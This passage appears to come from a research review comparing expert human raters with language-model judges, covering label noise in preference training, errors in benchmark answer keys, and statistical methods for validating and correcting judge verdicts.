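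Rao and Callison-Burch found no panel that was significantly more accurate than the best single judge on the same items. They chose that judge after seeing the scores, which gave it an advantage, so a panel may still be sensible for someone who doesn't know which model is best. Using models from different companies may not make the judges on a panel much more independent of each other. Rao and Callison-Burch cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, in which the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

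### How experts go wrong

Knowing a subject doesn't guarantee a correct verdict, even under good conditions. Krumdick and colleagues gave their annotators the reference answer, let them look things up and told them to mark a response wrong if it contained any mistake. All three annotators still gave the same definite verdict on only 54% of responses. On 14%, they either reached no consensus or mostly answered "not sure", and the researchers excluded those responses. Some of the disagreement reflects honest uncertainty, but the exclusions mean that the final answer key covers only the clearer cases.

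Experts hired to label responses usually have less help. They may have only a few minutes per item and no reference, so they may miss errors they would notice on a second reading. But more time doesn't guarantee a thorough search for errors, as the short reviews by OpenAI's contractors showed.

Time pressure is worse for experts working outside their specialty, like the non-radiologists in Zhou and colleagues' study, because they have to look up facts that a specialist already knows.

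Fluent but wrong responses can mislead experts as well as crowd workers, although experts should be harder to fool in their own field. Fluent text removes some of the clues experts usually use. A student who doesn't understand a topic often shows it in the wording, but a language model can explain a wrong diagnosis as confidently as a right one.

### When physicians see a model's answer

An expert who consults a language model may also adopt its mistakes. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, as follows:

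1. The physician chose an answer without help.
2. The physician saw the answer of a system built on Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, together with the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook.
3. The physician marked whether each passage supported the system's answer.
4. The physician kept or changed the original answer.

The researchers planted no wrong answers, and the invitation didn't mention that some of the system's answers would be wrong. Across 736 decisions, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse.

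The average conceals a large loss on the questions that the system got wrong. The published counts make it possible to separate these decisions:

| | System right (644 decisions) | System wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right before seeing its answer | 73.4% | 52.2% |
| Physician right afterwards | 89.6% | 33.7% |

The system was right in 87.5% of decisions and the physicians in 82.6%, so the physicians would have done better by accepting every answer it gave. They kept a wrong answer 61 times when the system had the right one, and gave up a right answer 17 times when the system was wrong. They also gave up six right answers that matched the system's, so copying it can't explain every reversal.

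Whether physicians kept their own answer or adopted the system's was closely related to whether they thought the cited passages supported the system. When a physician had been right and the system was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no passage seemed to support the system, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. Apparent support helped when the system was right. Physicians who had been wrong adopted its answer in 77% of cases with apparent support and 34% without.

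These numbers don't prove that citations caused the physicians to give up right answers. A physician who was already unsure might both change the answer and judge the passages generously. The physicians also rated the passages only after seeing the system's answer. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is observational and rests on few cases. An experiment could settle the question by randomly attaching supporting and merely relevant passages to right and wrong answers. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without help, so the system may not account for all of the improvement.

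The last step of the study resembles judging, because the physician had to decide whether to accept somebody else's answer. A paid rater makes a similar decision when reading a response that includes references, or a model's critique of that response. If the rater accepts the model's mistakes, the label is no longer an independent check on a model judge, and agreement between the rater and the judge will look better than it should. Krumdick and colleagues barred their annotators from using chatbots, which avoids one source of this problem. If experts saw a model's verdict only after recording their own, they could still learn from it and the original label would remain independent.

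### When each side should do better

The table below shows whether experts or model judges should usually do better under each condition. Most of the evidence comes from comparing different studies, not from experiments that changed one condition at a time.

| Condition | Who should do better | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| There is no reference, and the model reliably solves such questions | Model judge, or little difference | GPT-4o agreed well with experts on questions it could answer (Krumdick and colleagues) |
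| There is no reference, and the model often fails such questions | Expert in that field | Model judges' agreement with experts fell sharply, in one case to chance |
| There is a correct reference and only one acceptable answer | Little difference, so the model's lower cost decides | The judge mainly has to recognise the answer |
| The reference is one of several acceptable answers | Expert | Model judges rely more on its wording (*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*) |
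| The reference may be wrong | Expert with time to check it | A model may follow the mistake or overrule the reference unpredictably (Lee and colleagues) |
| The text contradicts itself, and time is short | Model judge | Qwen3 classified far more errors in radiology reports than radiologists did in about a minute each |
| Questions come from many fields, and each expert knows only one | Model judge | Experts lose much of their advantage outside their specialty |
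| Marks depend on customs that the instructions leave out | Expert who knows the customs | A second marker matched the first far more often than models did on students' mathematics |
| Several models agree, but nobody has checked them | Expert who hasn't seen their verdicts | The models may share a mistake (Rao and Callison-Burch) |
| The expert has already seen a model's answer | Depends on whether the model is right | Physicians improved when it was right and got worse when it was wrong (Chanda and colleagues) |
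| A program can check the response | Neither | Running the check is more reliable than either judge's reading |

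## What an expert preference label is worth beside a model judge

Suppose that a developer has 100 pairs of responses, each with one right and one wrong response. A model judge picks the right one 85% of the time, and an expert offers to label the same pairs with 70% accuracy. If their errors are independent, the expected results are:

| | Expert right | Expert wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge right | 59.5 | 25.5 | 85 |
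| Judge wrong | 10.5 | 4.5 | 15 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The expert and the judge agree on 64 pairs and are right on 93% of those. On the 36 pairs where they differ, the judge is right 71% of the time. A developer who knows only the two verdicts should therefore always follow the judge. If two such experts contradicted the judge, the judge would still be right 51% of the time, but if three did, the experts would be right 69% of the time.

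The expert's label is still useful for finding the judge's mistakes. The judge is wrong on 29% of the pairs where it and the expert disagree, but only 7% of the others. If a reviewer correctly settled the 36 disputes in every 100 pairs, accuracy would rise from 85% to 95.5%, leaving only the 4.5 pairs that both the judge and the expert got wrong. But real reviewers make mistakes, and disputed pairs are probably harder than average. A reviewer who was right on fewer than 71% of them would do worse than the judge alone.

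The developer pays for 100 labels and 36 reviews to correct 10.5 errors. Reviewing pairs at random would need no labels, but each review would correct an average of 0.15 errors instead of 0.29. If a review costs k times as much as a label, buying the labels is cheaper per corrected error when

(1 + 0.36k) / 0.105 < k / 0.15, so k > 2.9

Using an expert's quick choices to select pairs for review is worthwhile only if a review costs at least about three times as much as a quick choice.

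A second model judge would find disputes more cheaply than an expert. When two equally accurate judges differ, each is right half the time, so half the reviews correct an error by the first judge. But two models often make the same mistakes. If both are 85% accurate and share half their errors, their disputes include only 7.5 of the first judge's 15 errors per 100 questions. An expert with independent errors would expose 10.5.

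### When the expert and the judge share errors

The expert's advantage in finding mistakes shrinks if the expert and the judge tend to be wrong on the same pairs. In the table, their accuracies stay at 70% and 85%, and only the overlap between their errors changes.

| Pairs that both get wrong | Pairs in dispute | Right when they agree | Judge right when they differ | Accuracy after perfect adjudication |
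|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% (independent errors) | 36% | 93% | 71% | 95.5% |
| 9% | 27% | 88% | 78% | 91% |
| 12% | 21% | 85% | 86% | 88% |
| 15% (all the judge's errors) | 15% | 82% | 100% | 85% |

In the last row, the expert has repeated every mistake the judge made, so reviewing the disputes corrects none of them. An expert who consults a chatbot before choosing may repeat more of the judge's mistakes, as the dermatology physicians who adopted a system's wrong answers suggest.

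### Asking how sure the expert is

The example treats every expert label as 70% reliable, but experts often know when they are guessing. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, using BrainBench, the test of choosing between a real and an altered neuroscience abstract. In 503 choices on abstracts altered by GPT-4, neuroscientists were right about 70% of the time. Their accuracy was 63.2% when their confidence was low, 66.5% when it was moderate and 81.9% when it was high.

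The researchers combined these choices with those of three Llama 2 models, giving each choice more weight when the person or model was more confident. Adding a neuroscientist improved every combination of models, although the models were more accurate than the neuroscientists on average. When the researchers ignored confidence, adding a neuroscientist no longer produced a reliable improvement.

Adding a confidence rating to a preference label therefore takes little extra effort. A judge that is right 85% of the time on average may be close to guessing on some pairs, and on those a confident expert's label should override the judge's. But the benefit may be smaller with current models. Yáñez and colleagues chose models that were not the best on the test, because a person can add little to a much stronger model.

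### How many noisy labels training needs

A developer who wants labels for training may care less about any single mistake, because random errors partly cancel out over thousands of pairs. They still weaken what the model can learn. *ROPO* (2024) gives a formula for this in direct preference optimisation (DPO). If P is the true chance that raters prefer response A and a share e of the labels is flipped at random, the trained model learns the preference

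P′ = P + (1 − 2P)e

which rearranges to

P′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(P − ½)

If a fraction e of labels are flipped at random, every preference's distance from 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2e. If the true preference is 90%, a model trained on labels with 15% errors learns 78%, and one trained on labels with 30% errors learns 66%.

The random variation in an average of n labels is proportional to 1/√n, so a developer needs roughly 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many labels to detect a signal that is 1 − 2e times as strong.

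| Accuracy of the labels | Remaining signal, 1 − 2e | Labels needed for each error-free label |
|---|---|---|
| 95.5% | 0.91 | 1.2 |
| 85% | 0.70 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 0.40 | 6.3 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 25 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

Replacing 10,000 labels from the 85% judge would take about 31,000 from the 70% expert. An expert label on a new pair is therefore worth about a third of a judge's label.

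An expert label is worth even less on a pair that the judge has already labelled. On 100 pairs, the judge's labels carry as much information as 49 error-free labels (100 × 0.70²). Adding the expert's labels raises this to 53.5, provided that training gives less weight to pairs on which the expert and judge disagree. The 100 expert labels add about as much as nine more judge labels. Discarding the disputed pairs would leave 47, slightly below the judge's 49. If experts supply training labels at all, they should label pairs the judge has not.

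These calculations assume that every pair has the same error rate, that errors are independent of one another and of the responses' content, and that new pairs are as informative as old ones. The square rule is most accurate when raters' preferences between the two responses are close to even.

The assumption about content is the most doubtful. If an expert or a judge tends to choose the longer response when unsure, the model learns to write longer responses, and more labels with the same bias reinforce this. A smaller set from a rater with a different bias could be more valuable than the table suggests.

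Training methods can correct for random flips, but they can't recover the lost information. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of DPO that replaces the usual training loss L with

[(1 − e) × L(label as given) − e × L(label reversed)] / (1 − 2e)

At an error rate of 15%, this multiplies the two losses by 1.21 and 0.21. At 30%, it multiplies them by 1.75 and 0.75, so chance variation in the labels has a larger effect on training. The developer also has to know the error rate. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) assumes a known rate in its theory and tunes it by cross-validation in practice.

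In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), flipped labels lowered the win rate of ordinary DPO against a model trained on clean labels from 50.0% to as low as 34.5%. The paper's method, which gives less reliable labels less weight, reduced the relative error of ordinary DPO by 0.25 on average when the flips were random, but by only 0.14 when they depended on features of the responses.

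### What a judge can learn from physicians

Researchers can also use expert labels to train the judge. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, had physicians write 2,500 medical cases in Chinese, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria for a good response. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 52,209 verdicts from physicians about whether responses met these criteria. The table shows macro-F1 on 82,500 further verdicts, measured against two separate groups of physicians.

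| Judge | First group (mostly residents) | Second group (more senior) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 | 0.759 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 0.782 | 0.771 | 0.777 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 0.844 | 0.808 | 0.826 |

The two groups of physicians had an average macro-F1 of 0.772 against each other. The trained judge therefore matched each group better than the groups matched each other, and it also outperformed the much larger GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 did worse partly because it counted only 36.9% of the criteria as met, while the two physician groups counted 51.0% and 54.3%.

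The test shows less about how the judge would do on new cases. Zheng, Li and colleagues trained and tested the judge on responses from different models, but both sets of responses covered the same 250 cases. The judge could have learned how physicians usually apply a particular criterion in a particular case. That would help a developer who regularly tests new models on a fixed set of questions, but it might not help one who keeps adding questions.

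Buckley and colleagues ran the stricter test, using different cases for training and testing. After finding that commercial models often disagree with physicians on clinical scoring tasks, they tuned a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task.

| Task | Before tuning | After tuning | Physicians with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published diagnostic cases | 82% | 92% | 92% |
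| Landmark Diagnostic Cases | 46% | 61% | 67% |
| Grey Matters management cases | 72% | 80% | 95% |
| NEJM Healer teaching cases | 76% | 81% | 77% |
| Boston emergency cases | 87% | 91% | 88% |

Scores for only 93 responses to two Landmark cases raised the judge's agreement with physicians on Landmark cases by 15 points. If that gain held for 10,000 further responses, the judge would agree with physicians on about 1,500 more of them. Used directly as verdicts, the scores would have covered only the original 93 responses. The size of the gain is uncertain because the test included only four other Landmark cases.

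Cheaper methods that changed only the prompt were less reliable than tuning. Showing the model five scored examples lowered its agreement on the teaching cases from 76% to 67%, and an automatic search for a better prompt lowered it on the management cases from 72% to 63%. When most responses had similar scores, the tuned model tended to give the most common scores unless the researchers repeated examples with rarer scores in training. Even then, kappa on the emergency cases fell from 0.68 to 0.60 while raw agreement rose.

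Buckley and colleagues suggest starting with 50 to 100 responses that range from poor to excellent, each scored by at least two physicians. Labelling only a strong model's responses would do little to help the judge recognise bad ones.

A tuned judge also learns the panel's mistakes and preferences. In one case, a woman with a racing heart had a fistula between the oesophagus and the sac around the heart, a complication of an earlier heart procedure. GPT-5 suggested three explanations involving abnormal heart rhythms, but the tuned judge gave the answer the top score, which is for naming the correct diagnosis. The researchers think the judge may have learned the physicians' leniency. Both studies measure agreement with physicians, so neither shows that tuning made the judges more accurate.

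### Are experts selling correctness or professional judgment?

One view is that developers should stop paying experts to choose between answers when the questions have checkable answers. The calculations above support this when the judge is clearly more accurate than the expert, as Qwen3 was in Wang and colleagues' test on radiology reports. There is also a strong case for stopping with code, because running a program is a more reliable check than asking anyone to choose.

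However, a checkable answer doesn't guarantee that the judge can find it. On financial and reasoning questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer, its choices without a reference were right only about 65% of the time. If a specialist were right on 85% of such pairs, each of the specialist's labels would be worth

(0.70 / 0.30)² = 5.4

of the judge's labels. Experts also had a large advantage in marking students' mathematics, even though the models had a reference and a rubric. A developer should therefore test both the judge and a few experts on a sample of its own questions before deciding which labels to buy.

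The opposing view is that developers pay experts to judge things an answer key can't mark, such as caution, relevance and professional norms. One *ClinConsensus* case describes a 62-year-old man with high blood pressure who wakes with chest pain and sweating. A key might record only the likely diagnosis, a problem with the blood supply to the heart. The physicians' criteria also require a response to treat the situation as an emergency, list warning signs early and ask for missing information such as vital signs. Across all cases, models met 60.2% of the general criteria, such as clear communication and safety warnings. They met only 38.8% of the case-specific criteria, so the physicians' knowledge of particular cases was harder for them to supply.

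*Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* seems to support this view too. The study gave models from 2024 and early 2025 the guidelines for five labelling tasks in finance, law and biomedicine. Four models without extended reasoning matched between 64% and 69% of the experts' labels on average. Even within law, the results ranged from 84% to 87% on one task and from 43% to 47% on another. Extended reasoning rarely made a significant difference. One explanation is that the experts followed conventions that the guidelines left out. But no new experts labelled the same items, so it is unclear whether another specialist would have matched more than 69%. Newer models may also do better.

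The best evidence that a model judge can apply professional norms comes from contract law. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), 16 professors made 2,918 choices between short answers to students' questions. Many questions had no single right answer, so the professors chose the answer they would rather give a student. They agreed with one another more often than a shared preference for AI-written answers would explain, which suggests a common standard. A model judge, Llama 4 Maverick, agreed with the majority of the other professors about as often as the best-aligned professor did, and more often than most of the professors did.

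This result may make the judge look better than it is. When one answer came from a professor and the other from a model, the professors chose the model's answer about 75% of the time. A judge that always recognised and chose the model's answer would also have agreed with them often. Salinas and colleagues would need to report agreement separately for pairs of model answers to rule this out. The professors also tended to prefer longer answers, a preference that a model judge can easily imitate.

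The evidence suggests that experts contribute professional judgment, but a bare preference label is a poor way to collect it. The clinicians who ranked GPT-OSS 120B first had also given it the most low scores for harmlessness, which the ranking alone would not have shown. The law professors, who could separately flag an answer as harmful to a student's learning, flagged 12.1% of their colleagues' answers and 3.5% of the models', with rates for individual colleagues ranging from 1% to almost 40%. A developer who cares about caution would do better to ask experts about it directly.

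### Four uses of an expert hour

The time estimates below come from different studies and subjects, so they give only a rough idea of what an hour buys.

| Use | What an hour might produce | What the result covers | When it is most useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between responses | Six or seven choices, at nine minutes each | One pair per choice, unless the choices train a judge | The expert knows the subject and the judge often fails |
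| Writing references | One question and its answer | Every response to that question | There is one acceptable answer and the judge can't find it |
| Writing rubrics | Between one and a half and three criteria | Every response to that case | A good response has to meet several requirements |
| Adjudicating disputes | A few careful verdicts | The disputed items, and sometimes an error in the key | The judge disagrees with an expert or another model |

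Choosing between responses is usually the weakest use of an expert when the judge is more accurate than the expert. The main exception is a small set of labels for calibrating or testing a judge. Zheng, Li and colleagues trained judges on marks given against written criteria, as did Buckley and colleagues, so their results don't show that an equally small number of pairwise choices would work as well.

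The financial professionals in Krumdick and colleagues' study spent about an hour writing each question and its reference answer. Suppose a developer wants to judge 20 pairs of responses to a question that GPT-4o can't answer. At the rates in that study, GPT-4o would choose correctly on about 13 pairs without a reference and 18 with one. An expert who was right 70% of the time would choose correctly on 14 and need three hours, at nine minutes per pair. For questions GPT-4o can answer, a reference would add only one or two correct choices, so the developer should first find out which questions the judge fails.

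Writing rubrics takes much more time. For *ClinConsensus*, physicians spent 8 to 16 hours writing each case, including its criteria, and another two to four hours reviewing it. The researchers put the total cost at roughly RMB 1.6 million. That implies only about RMB 40 to 46 per hour, which seems low for physicians, so a buyer should be careful about budgeting from either the hours or the total cost.

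A rubric can include requirements that an expert's own answer would omit. When physicians from leading hospitals answered 285 of the *ClinConsensus* cases, their responses met an average of 10 of the 30 criteria. Some criteria may go beyond what a good answer needs, but a reference answer copied from a typical physician's reply would have left out much of what other physicians considered important.

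The criteria still have to be specific enough for people to apply consistently. In one *ClinConsensus* case, a patient with diabetes had chest tightness and high blood pressure, and the two groups of physicians gave very different verdicts on the same response (a macro-F1 of 0.253). The response gave sensible general advice, but the groups disagreed about whether this satisfied criteria asking for particular instructions. Settling a few such cases before paying for thousands of verdicts would show the developer which criteria to rewrite.

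Adjudicating disputes between judges needs fewer expert verdicts than labelling everything, but each verdict has to be better than the ones it replaces. The reviewer should have enough time and access to reference works, and should not know which verdict came from the model. The developer should also include some items on which the judges agreed, to catch shared errors.

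## Checking a model judge against a key that experts wrote

Testers usually treat the experts' answer key as the truth when they check a model judge. Suppose each item has two possible verdicts and 10% of the key is wrong. A judge that never makes a mistake contradicts the key on those items, so it scores only 90%. An expert who repeats every mistake in the key and makes mistakes on another 2% of the items scores 98%, despite being right on only 88%. The expert therefore scores 8 points higher than the judge, even though the judge's true accuracy is 12 points higher.

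If a share w of the key is wrong, a judge is wrong on a share e of the items, and both are wrong on a share s, then

score = 1 − w − e + 2s

Errors in the key that are unrelated to the judges' errors narrow the gaps between the judges' scores, by a fifth if 10% of the key is wrong, but don't change the judges' order. Shared errors can change the order. If one judge is five percentage points less accurate than another, it still scores higher when the share of questions that both it and the key get wrong is more than 2.5 points larger than the other judge's. Experts with the same training as the people who wrote the key are likely to share some of its errors, as are models that learned the published answers.

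Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a weak model's answers make an especially bad key for stronger models. Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and a tester uses its answers as the key. Two new models get the same questions right, plus a further 5% for the first and 15% for the second. Each additional right answer contradicts the key, so the first model scores 95% and the second 85%, although their true accuracies are 85% and 95%.

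### Errors in keys that people had already checked

In *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) revised Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems. They edited 647 problems (14.6%) and called the result Omni-MATH-2. Many edits only repaired formatting or restored missing information, so 14.6% is not the share of wrong answers. They also tagged 247 problems that a judge can't mark against a single final answer, such as those that ask for a proof or depend on a missing figure.

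Omni-Judge, an older model trained to mark this set, and GPT-5 mini then each marked GPT-5's answers to the other 4,181 problems. They disagreed on 338 answers, and two mathematicians reviewed 100 of these. In 14 cases, the problem or the reference answer was faulty. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest. The judges disagreed on only 8% of the answers, so at these rates Omni-Judge made about 280 mistakes that GPT-5 mini avoided, or about 7% of its verdicts. The choice of judge still affected the ranking of the five models tested, and Gemini 3 Pro moved into first place when GPT-5 mini did the marking.

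The better judge can also lose a point because of a faulty reference. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference lists (2, 1), (3, 1) and their reversals. But (9, 2) also works, since 17 divides 85, and GPT-5 gave a general formula that includes it. GPT-5 mini rejected GPT-5's answer because its instructions were to treat the reference as correct. Omni-Judge accepted the answer, though for the wrong reasons.

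Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025, since updated to include models from 2026) checked the reference answers in *PHYSICS* more thoroughly. Physics-trained annotators wrote solutions to problems from PhD qualifying examinations, and a second annotator checked each one. Language-model agents then solved every problem without seeing the reference, compared the results and corrected any error they could establish by an independent derivation. This audit corrected a reference answer in 245 of the 1,034 released problems (24%). The researchers later reviewed answers that all five leading models had missed, confirmed defects in another 75 problems and removed them.

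Models that audit an answer key can add errors to it. The auditing agents included GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, which then came first and third among the 53 models tested. If they "corrected" some right answers to match their own mistakes, the new key inflates their scores. The advantage is probably small, since DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which was not an auditor, scored 88.2%, compared with GPT-6 Astra's 90.4%. Experts could check a random sample of the corrections to find out whether this happened.

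Medical keys contain errors too, but not all of them affect a judge's score. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedErrBench*, found wrong labels on 7.5% of the English test items in a collection of clinical texts similar to MEDEC. Most of these labels gave the wrong type of error, such as calling a treatment error a management error, so they wouldn't affect a test of whether a judge can tell that a text contains an error. Clinicians also found problems in about 12% of the Arabic items, and some of these, such as outdated procedures, could affect such a test.

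Even executed tests can be wrong. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which a model must fix a reported problem in real software, and a program tests the result. Three engineers independently reviewed each task before the set's release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a new audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve. At least six engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and they found serious flaws in 82 (59.4%). In one, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the task description, so a working solution that uses another name fails.

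The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed, which are the most likely to have flaws. The 82 flawed tasks mean that at least 16% of the full set is flawed. The true share could be higher because the audit did not check 362 of the tasks.

These flaws favour models that have seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning included details from the software's release notes about a parameter that the tests required but the description did not. Such a model resembles the expert who shares the key's errors, and it can outscore a better programmer who only follows the description.

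OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the set's 731 tasks are broken. By the engineers' count alone, 34.1% were broken and 65.9% were sound. The best model passed 80.3%, so it must have passed many broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete solutions, so errors in a key can raise scores as well as lower them.

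### A validation procedure

A developer can reduce these problems by checking the judge and the key together:

1. **Choose the items.** Use an independent key where possible, and draw the items at random from the kind of responses the judge will mark.
2. **Run the judge blind.** Hide the key's verdicts and the names of the systems that wrote the responses. Give the judge a reference answer only if it will have one in ordinary use, and don't adjust its prompt on these items.
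3. **Adjudicate the disagreements.** Reviewers should not know which verdict came from the judge and which from the key. They should also reach their own view before reading anyone's reasoning, as the engineers who audited SWE-Bench Pro did.
4. **Adjudicate a sample of the agreements.** Mix these items with the disagreements so that reviewers can't tell them apart.
5. **Correct the key.** Remove items for which no single verdict is defensible, and publish the number of corrections and removals.
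6. **Rescore every judge**, including any experts in the comparison.
7. **Report an interval** that includes the uncertainty from checking only some of the agreements.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues took several of these steps with their own judge, GLM-5.3-Flash. They first tested it on answers with known verdicts, and it gave the expected verdict on 202 of 204 target answers. They then compared it with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 476 answers. The two judges disagreed on 31, and four people who knew the models only as "A" and "B" sided with GLM-5.3-Flash on 27 and with DeepSeek on 4.

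If both judges were right whenever they agreed, GLM-5.3-Flash judged 99.2% of the answers correctly. The researchers don't report checking the 445 answers on which the judges agreed. If both judges were wrong on 2% of those, GLM-5.3-Flash made about 13 mistakes instead of four, and its accuracy was 97.3%.

### Why reviewing only the disagreements misleads

Suppose a judge marks 1,000 responses, each with two possible verdicts. The key is wrong on 100 of them and the judge on 120, including 60 where both are wrong.

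| | Key right | Key wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge right | 840 | 40 | 880 |
| Judge wrong | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The judge matches the key on 900 of 1,000 responses and scores 90%, two points above its true accuracy of 88%. Reviewers then settle the 100 disagreements correctly, confirming the key on 60 and correcting it on 40. This raises the judge's score to 94%, which is six points too high. Reviewing only the disagreements can never lower a judge's score, because every correction changes a response that was counted as wrong to one counted as right.

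Checking some of the 900 agreements corrects this. In a random sample of 150, reviewers would expect to find ten on which the judge and the key are both wrong. That implies 60 among all 900 and brings the estimate back down to 88%, with a 95% interval from about 84% to 92%. To narrow the interval, the developer would have to review more agreements, since the sample of 150 is the main source of uncertainty.

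A partial review can also favour one judge over another. Suppose a second judge is right on 90% of the responses and its errors are independent of the first judge's and the key's.

| | True accuracy | Original key | After reviewing the first judge's disagreements | After reviewing both judges' disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 88% | 90% | 94% | 88.6% |
| Second judge | 90% | 82% | 85.2% | 90.6% |

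Reviewing only the first judge's disagreements with the key widens its false lead over the second. Reviewing every response on which either judge disagrees with the key takes 238 reviews and puts the judges in the right order, because only six responses remain on which both judges and the key are wrong. Real model judges share errors, so more mistakes would remain, and reviewers still need to check a sample of the responses on which both judges agree with the key.

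Omni-MATH-2 has an example of mistakes that a review of disagreements would miss because both judges made them. GPT-5 correctly answered that 28 problems with missing figures did not contain enough information to solve. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 of these answers wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. A review of the two judges' disagreements would have covered only one of the 28 answers.

### Counting a judge's false alarms

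Developers also use model judges to count false statements, and a count needs the same kind of check. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions about heart disease without access to the guidelines. GPT-4.1-mini split each answer into separate claims and compared them with passages from the guidelines. Over three runs with each of four search methods, it flagged 606 claims as false. The researchers then audited every flag:

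| Result of the audit | Flagged claims |
|---|---|
| The claim contradicts the guideline | 284 |
| The claim agrees with the guideline | 235 |
| The claim is right according to another source, and the guideline doesn't contradict it | 50 |
| The claim follows a different version of the guideline | 37 |

A judge's precision is the share of its flags that are correct, which was 47% here. Anyone who trusted the flags would have reported more than twice as many errors as the judge had correctly flagged. Many flags repeated the same claim, so the 606 flags covered 160 distinct claims, of which 59 were false. Counting each flagged claim as one error would have given 2.7 times the number that were false.

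The audit may have somewhat understated the verifier's precision. A physician confirmed the researchers' provisional "false" labels, but the paper describes no such confirmation for the 235 claims labelled as the verifier's mistakes. GPT-5.4, acting as a second judge, rejected 113 of those 235 claims. If it was right about all 113, the verifier's precision would rise, but only to 66%.

Precision doesn't measure how many false claims a judge accepts. The physician therefore reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing any model's verdict, and found five that were wrong. The sample deliberately included all 11 accepted claims that the second judge disputed. Three of those were wrong, as were two of the other 89. Weighting the two groups by their actual frequency gives an error rate of 3.2%, with an interval from 0.7% to 6.7%. This weighting lets a developer concentrate reviews on suspicious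 items without distorting the estimate.

The verifier accepted 14,274 claims, and at an error rate of 3.2%, about 450 of those were probably false. It also flagged 606 claims as false, but only 284 of them were. That makes roughly 740 false claims in total, so there may have been more errors than the verifier flagged, even though more than half of its flags were wrong.

### Correcting many verdicts with a few trusted labels

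A developer who has measured a judge's errors on a small sample can use them to correct its verdicts on a much larger set. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for this. Applied to a model judge, it estimates the share of right responses as

(share the judge accepts in the large set) − (share it accepts in the trusted sample − share that is really right there)

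Suppose a judge accepts 80% of 10,000 responses from a new model. Experts label another 200 of the model's responses, chosen at random. The judge accepts 82% of these, but the experts find only 75% of them right. The judge's rate is seven points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate of the model's accuracy is 80 − 7 = 73%.

The 95% interval around this estimate is

± 1.96 × √(variance of the judge's errors / n + variance of its verdicts / N)

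where n is the number of trusted labels and N the number of other verdicts. The variance depends on all the judge's mistakes, including those that cancel out in the average. If the judge wrongly accepted 20 of the 200 responses and wrongly rejected 6, the margin is 5.0 points. The expert labels alone would give an estimate of 75% with a margin of 6.0 points.

The method doesn't depend on the judge being accurate, but it has three other conditions. The trusted sample and the large set must come from the same population, so a developer can't label only the hard or disputed responses unless the calculation weights them correctly. The judge must also be independent of the trusted sample, so the developer can't tune its prompt on the same 200 responses. Finally, the experts' labels must be correct. If they are four points too generous on average, the corrected estimate will be too, however many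 verdicts the judge adds.

When a judge is poor, the correction adds more noise than the extra verdicts remove, and the interval can be wider than with the expert labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative. In the example, the best weight is about 0.7, and the margin falls from 5.0 points to 4.7. About 130 additional expert labels would reduce the margin as much as the 10,000 verdicts do, even though the judge is right 87% of the time.

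The estimate in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) accounts for how often the judge accepts right responses and how often it accepts wrong ones. It can also allow for a judge that is more reliable on some groups of responses than on others.

### Why a judge may save only half of the expert labels

The gain in the example is typical of a more general limit. Dorner and colleagues show that if ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, the judge can multiply the value of the trusted labels by at most

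1 / (1 − ρ²)

They then prove that this factor can't exceed two when the judge grades a model's responses correctly no more often than the model answers correctly. With 500 expert labels, even unlimited verdicts from such a judge would help no more than another 500 expert labels.

High agreement with the experts' key doesn't guarantee that a judge is useful. If a model gets 90 of 100 responses right and a judge gives the right verdict on 90 of them, the judge's value depends on which ten verdicts are wrong.

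| The judge's ten mistakes | What 500 expert labels are worth with the judge's help |
|---|---|
| It accepts all ten wrong responses | 500 |
| It accepts five wrong responses and rejects five right ones | 623 |
| It rejects ten right responses | 900 |

The judge in the first row accepts everything, so its verdicts contain no information about the model. A developer who looked only at the 90% agreement would consider the three judges equally useful.

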